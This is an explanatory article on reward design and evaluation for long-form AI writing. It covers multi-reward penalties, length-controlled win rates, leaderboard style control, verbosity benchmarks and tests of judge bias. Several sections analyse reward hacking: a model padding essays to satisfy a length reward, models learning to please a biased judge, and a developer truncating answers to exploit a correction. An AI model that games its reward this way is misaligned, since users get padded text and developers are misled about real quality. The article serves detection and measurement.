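A reward for quality can conflict with the requested length. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an advertising slogan that must start with "X" and have at most 15 words. A slogan that follows these instructions scores 8.9 for quality and one that doesn't scores 9.0, so training on quality alone would favour the slogan that doesn't follow them.

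Their method uses a reward model for quality and a second model that checks whether a response meets every explicit requirement. If it fails any of them, the method subtracts a penalty just large enough to put it below the group's average:

penalty = (n · v + n · γ − sum of all scores) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of responses, k is how many fail, v is the highest score among those that fail, and γ is how far below the average the failing responses must end up. Suppose three responses score 8, 7 and 4, and the first is too long. With γ at 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. The scores become 4, 7 and 4, with an average of 5, so training makes the overlong response less likely despite its high original score. If every response fails, the method discards the group.

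A fixed average of the quality score and the pass-or-fail result doesn't guarantee this. When most of the group fails, the group's average score is low, and a well-written response that fails can still score above it.

The team compared several rewards for Qwen2.5-32B. Claude 4 Sonnet graded the WritingBench responses here, so the scores aren't comparable with those for LongWriter-Zero. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as word counts.

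| Reward | WritingBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.14 | 83.4% |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 80.4% |
| Requirements only | 5.73 | 82.8% |
| Fixed average of both | 7.13 | 84.0% |
| RLMR's penalty | 7.34 | 87.1% |
| RLMR's penalty, uninformative groups removed | 7.93 | 86.7% |

With the quality reward alone, responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average and the model became worse at following instructions. (The paper's text gives this model's WritingBench score as 6.35, but the model improved by either figure.) Training on requirements alone made the writing worse. Combining the two avoided both problems, and the penalty worked better than the fixed average. But most of RLMR's advantage on WritingBench came from removing groups of responses that offered little to learn from, such as those where every response scored very high or very low.

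Human experts preferred the full method to the fixed average in 33.5% of 200 comparisons; the rest were ties or losses. Liao and colleagues used a language model to check every requirement, including length, though a short program would count words more reliably.

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) also found that training with a general reward model led to long, wordy answers. The researchers instead trained a much smaller model to score each answer against a reference answer. GPT-4 rated the language models trained with the two reward models almost equally, at 3.99 and 3.98 out of 5, but human evaluators noticed the wordiness. The reference may have helped by giving the scorer an example of a suitable length.

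### When padding pays

Suppose someone asks for a 2,000-word essay and the model can write only 1,200 good words. It can stop there or add 800 words that restate them. Under LongWriter-Zero's length reward, the short essay gets 1,200 / 1,800, or 0.67, and the padded one gets 1. An essay with 2,000 good words also gets 1, so a length reward alone can't distinguish it from the padded one.

Suppose we add a quality reward that gives the short essay 0.8 and the padded one 0.5. Padding gains 0.33 for length and loses 0.3 for quality, so it raises the total reward if length has more than about 47% of the weight. If the quality model barely penalizes the repetition and gives the padded essay 0.7, that threshold drops to about 23%.

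A third reward for avoiding repetition helps only if it recognises reworded copies. With equal weights for all three:

| Essay | Length | Quality | No repetition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 good words | 0.67 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Padded, check misses it | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Padded, check catches it | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| 2,000 good words | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.93 |

Padding earns a slightly higher reward than stopping early if the check misses the copies. If the check catches them and the other two rewards keep equal weights, padding earns a higher reward only when length has more than 51% of the total weight.

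Under LongWriter-Zero's scaling, if a group has two short essays and two padded ones, the padded pair gets +1 for length and −1 for quality, and the short pair gets the opposite. These scores cancel out whether the padding lowered the quality score by 0.3 or by 0.03. The result then depends on the repetition check, and if it misses the copies, training doesn't favor the short essays. An essay with 2,000 good words would score higher than either kind, but training can make such essays more common only if the model already writes one occasionally.

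RLMR's penalty would favour padding here. Suppose the short essay scores 8 for quality and the padded one scores 5, but only the padded one meets the length requirement. In a group of these two, the penalty is 5, which lowers the short essay's score to 3 and leaves the padded one ahead. The developer could prevent this by adding a requirement that no passage restate an earlier one, so that both essays fail. But a 1,200-word essay with a note explaining that there was nothing useful to add would fail too.

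## Testing whether the text has improved

A model that scores higher after training may write better, or it may only have learned to produce what the evaluation rewards. The two cases are hard to tell apart when the evaluation shares a flaw with the training signal. If the reward came from an AI judge that favours long answers, the trained model will write long answers, and a second judge with the same bias will give them higher scores whether or not the writing is better.

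Human votes can have the same problem. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that developers who enter more models and collect more votes may gain an advantage by adapting to the site. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, in July 2026 the site also began ranking models with reward models built on millions of its users' preferences. If a developer trains a model on similar votes, this ranking will share any errors in those votes.

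### Win rates at equal length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much results on AlpacaEval depended on length. GPT-4 Turbo, which is both the judge and the baseline, won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be as concise as possible without leaving out anything necessary.

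Their correction fits a formula to the judge's choices. The probability that model m beats the baseline b on request x is

σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x).

The first term, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in the models' overall strength. In the second, d is how much longer m's answer is than b's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across requests. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. Its value is 0.76 at one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and never more than 1. The third term allows for some requests being harder for the baseline than others. Setting d to zero removes the length term, and averaging the resulting probabilities over all requests gives the length-controlled win rate.

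Suppose a model wins 60% of the time on a typical request. On the logit scale that is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If φ is 0.4 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, length contributes about 0.3. Subtracting this leaves 0.11, which gives a corrected win rate of σ(0.11), or about 53%. The correction therefore attributes 7 of the model's 10 percentage points above 50% to length.

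With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% for concise answers to 51.6% for detailed ones. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The Arena votes weren't corrected for length, so the closer match suggests that length influenced the AI judge more than the human voters, though it may have influenced both.

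The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's worst answers to a few characters, and the formula would then attribute their losses to length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the win rate was 3.7% without the correction and 25.9% with it. Discouraging large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

### When the correction removes deserved credit

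The formula includes an answer's length but not how much useful information the answer contains. If a model's longer answers win because they give biology students facts they need, φ includes some of that advantage and the correction removes it. Dubois and colleagues state that their method assumes the evaluator wants to compare the answers as if they had the same length.

An alternative is to compare answers that really are about equally long. Hu and colleagues, who divided quality into desirability and information mass, had GPT-4 write reference answers in five ranges: up to 200 words, 200–400 and so on up to 1,000. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference in the same range. They tested it on answers that GPT-4 had written under three instructions, with both people and GPT-4 as judges:

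| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, ordinary references | Length-controlled win rate | People, matched references | GPT-4, matched references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu's team compares the first two columns and concludes that the length-controlled win rate is badly wrong. But the first column records people's judgments of answers of different lengths, so the two columns measure different things. The third column is a fairer comparison. The length-controlled rate is within 6 points of it for the first two instructions. For the third, the rate is almost 10 points too low, which suggests that the correction discounted real improvements.

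The table also shows that length affected people's choices. Their preference for the detailed, relevant and logical answers was 16.7 points above an even score against ordinary references and 8.9 points above against references matched for length.

The team also used AdapAlpaca to check how much of DPO's benefit came from length. DPO had made the answers of three Tülu 2 models 39–45% longer and raised their AlpacaEval win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points. With reference answers of similar length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, so most of the improvement remained.

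Matching by length also has weaknesses. A reference that GPT-4 stretched to 900 words may be padded, which makes it easier to beat. The length ranges are wide enough to pair a 20-word answer with a 190-word reference. And if a question needs only 40 words, comparing two 900-word answers can't show that both are far too long.

### Style control on leaderboards

Chatbot Arena introduced a correction similar to AlpacaEval's in August 2024. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, it adds four features to the Bradley–Terry formula: the length of the response and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, the feature is

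(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

which is then rescaled. Twenty extra tokens therefore matter much more between responses of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33 before rescaling) than between responses of 500 and 520 (0.02). AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, while the Arena estimates one for all of them.

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while the other three features had coefficients of 0.019 to 0.031. A rescaled length difference of 1 would give the longer of two otherwise equal responses a 56% chance of winning. Controlling for all four features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS, the group that ran the site, warns that length and quality may have a common cause. For example, explaining the reasoning behind an answer can make it longer and better.

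The site still uses style control but has adjusted it for different tasks. In August 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the search leaderboard would default to rankings without style control, because style had different effects there. Arena's *sentiment control* also corrects for the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the response. Since May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the formula has also corrected for two biases in votes from chats that the site turns into comparisons partway through. One favours the response on the left, and the other favours models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

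These corrections cover only features that someone has thought to measure, and they estimate the effect of those features from votes. In 2026, the site added a factuality score that looks for errors directly, so it can penalise a false statement without penalising a response for being long. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that both the corrections and the score address the worry that good presentation can lead people to choose a response full of false information. Arena doesn't consider it wrong to reward style, since formatting and prose help people understand a response.

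### Measuring unnecessary length

A win rate at equal length does not show whether a model writes more than the reader needs. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measure this with YapBench, a set of 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. Sixty are unclear, such as "help" or "42", and call for a brief question in return. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient. The score is the number of extra characters:

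max(0, length of the response − length of the shortest answer).

For "Who wrote 1984?", the shortest answer is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25 and scores 12, though few readers would object to it, so a small score isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers take the median score in each category, then average the three medians:

| Model | Unclear prompts | Single facts | One line of code | Average |
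|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest average of the 76 models and settings in the test, and GLM-4.5 had the highest. A model can do well in one category and badly in another. GPT-5 added less to factual answers than any other model, but its typical reply to an unclear prompt was more than 270 characters too long. Newer models tended to write more, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21, so release date explains about 4% of the variation. These results cover models available by the end of 2025, and the team maintains a live leaderboard for newer ones.

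YapBench does not check whether answers are correct, because Borisov and colleagues consider its prompts easy enough for nearly any current chat model. Its formula never penalises an answer for being too short, so an empty response would get the best possible score, zero. A developer who trained a model to minimise the score could therefore make it curt in all its answers. Borisov and colleagues plan to add tasks that need detail as a control.

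For a developer working on essays or explanations, the benchmark is most useful as a check for side effects. If the median excess on factual questions rises from 50 characters to 250 after training, the model has started using its longer style where it isn't needed, even if its essays have improved.

### Testing the judge first

Before relying on an AI judge, a developer can test it on pairs of texts for which the right choice is known. Soumik (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 this way in *Judging the Judges*. To make the pairs, one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, expanded 50 short answers without adding facts, raising their average length from 64 words to 178. An unbiased judge should call these pairs ties. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. With no ties, a score of +0.44 would mean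 that the judge chose the longer answer 72% of the time.

Soumik also tested ways to make the judges more reliable. In the combined method in the table, the judge reasons step by step and scores five criteria, then compares the answers again in the opposite order. If the two verdicts differ, the result is a tie. The last two columns show how often each judge agreed with human votes on 400 comparisons from another benchmark.

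| Judge | Length bias, simple prompt | Length bias, combined method | Agreement, simple prompt | Agreement, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 58.0% | 69.5% |

With the simple prompt, three judges favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones. Its score of −0.12 is weak evidence, because that is a difference of only six pairs out of 50. In 16 of the pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, so the scores measure a preference for length more than for padding.

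The combined method clearly raised three judges' agreement with people, but it also shifted all three towards preferring longer answers. A developer who checked only agreement would have missed this shift. The human votes may also favour length, so a judge could match them better by becoming more biased.

In 25 other pairs, a program cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was better. With the simple prompt, every judge chose the longer version at least 88% of the time. A developer needs both kinds of pair, because a judge that always chose the longer text would pass on these pairs and fail on the first kind.

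Formatting had a larger effect than length. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges strongly favoured the one with headings, lists or bold text. On a sample of 30 pairs, these four chose it 73–97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human readers. The preference was much weaker for creative writing, where GPT-4o favoured plain prose. A judge's bias on technical answers may therefore be a poor predictor of its bias on stories.

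### A test procedure

Suppose a developer has trained a model to explain science to families and students. The test should compare fresh responses from the model before and after training, since you can't always tell an improvement from a new fault using a fixed collection of texts.

The first step is a blind comparison at matched length, to detect gains that come only from writing more. Readers see the two responses in random order without knowing which model wrote which. The developer can match lengths by generating several responses per prompt from each model and pairing those within 10% of each other in length. The matched responses may be unusual for both models, so the developer should also compare responses of natural length, which are what users will receive. A clearly higher win rate at natural length than at matched length suggests that length, or something that goes with it, explains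 the difference, but small samples can't settle this. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, and it takes about 1,070 comparisons to make chance an unlikely explanation for a 53% win rate.

Next, the developer should ask readers separately which response is clearer, which is more accurate, which is more coherent, and which is more honest about uncertainty. This shows when a gain in one quality has hidden a loss in another, as when a model wins overall because its answers are more accurate, even though they have become harder to follow. Since one obvious fault can lower a reader's ratings for everything else, it helps to give each question to different readers or to ask them to mark the passage that decided their answer. The questions should also cover qualities that the reward left out, because those are the most likely to have got worse during training.

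The readers who judge the text should come from the intended audience, because experts and lay readers can rank the same texts differently. Testing with this audience exposes text that suits the people who labelled the training data but not the people who will use the model. The developer should also report each group's results separately. If parents and students have opposite preferences, for example, these can cancel out in the overall win rate.

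An AI judge can assess far more responses than people can, but it should be one that wasn't used in training, so that it can expose gains that appear only in the training judge's scores. In a test by Dubois and colleagues, Mistral Large won 28% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo when Claude 3 Opus was the judge and 46% when Mistral Large judged its own answers. The five models ranked the same with both judges, so a judge's bias can change the size of a gain without changing the order. A new judge may also share the training judge's biases. Four of Soumik's five judges shared a preference for formatting, and judges from different companies have preferred AI prose to expert prose. The developer should therefore test the new judge with padded, shortened and reformatted texts, and compare its verdicts with those of human readers on a sample.

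The last step is to test what readers understood and remember. Half of the students read the old model's explanation of autumn leaves and half read the new one's. Each student should see only one version, since the first would teach them the answers to questions about the second. The developer takes the text away, asks why leaves turn yellow and what the red pigment might be for, and records the answers and the reading time. This exposes text that people like but don't understand, such as prose that a length penalty has compressed. It also exposes confidently stated errors that readers repeat. Readers of a story could retell the plot, which would reveal contradictions and missing links but not whether the story was worth reading.

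This measure can also show whether extra length is useful. Suppose the new model's explanations are twice as long and have almost no advantage at matched length. If students who read them answer eight questions out of ten correctly, compared with six for students who read the old model's, the extra length has helped them learn, and a length-controlled win rate would have missed that improvement. If both groups answer six correctly and the new text takes twice as long to read, the extra length has not helped.
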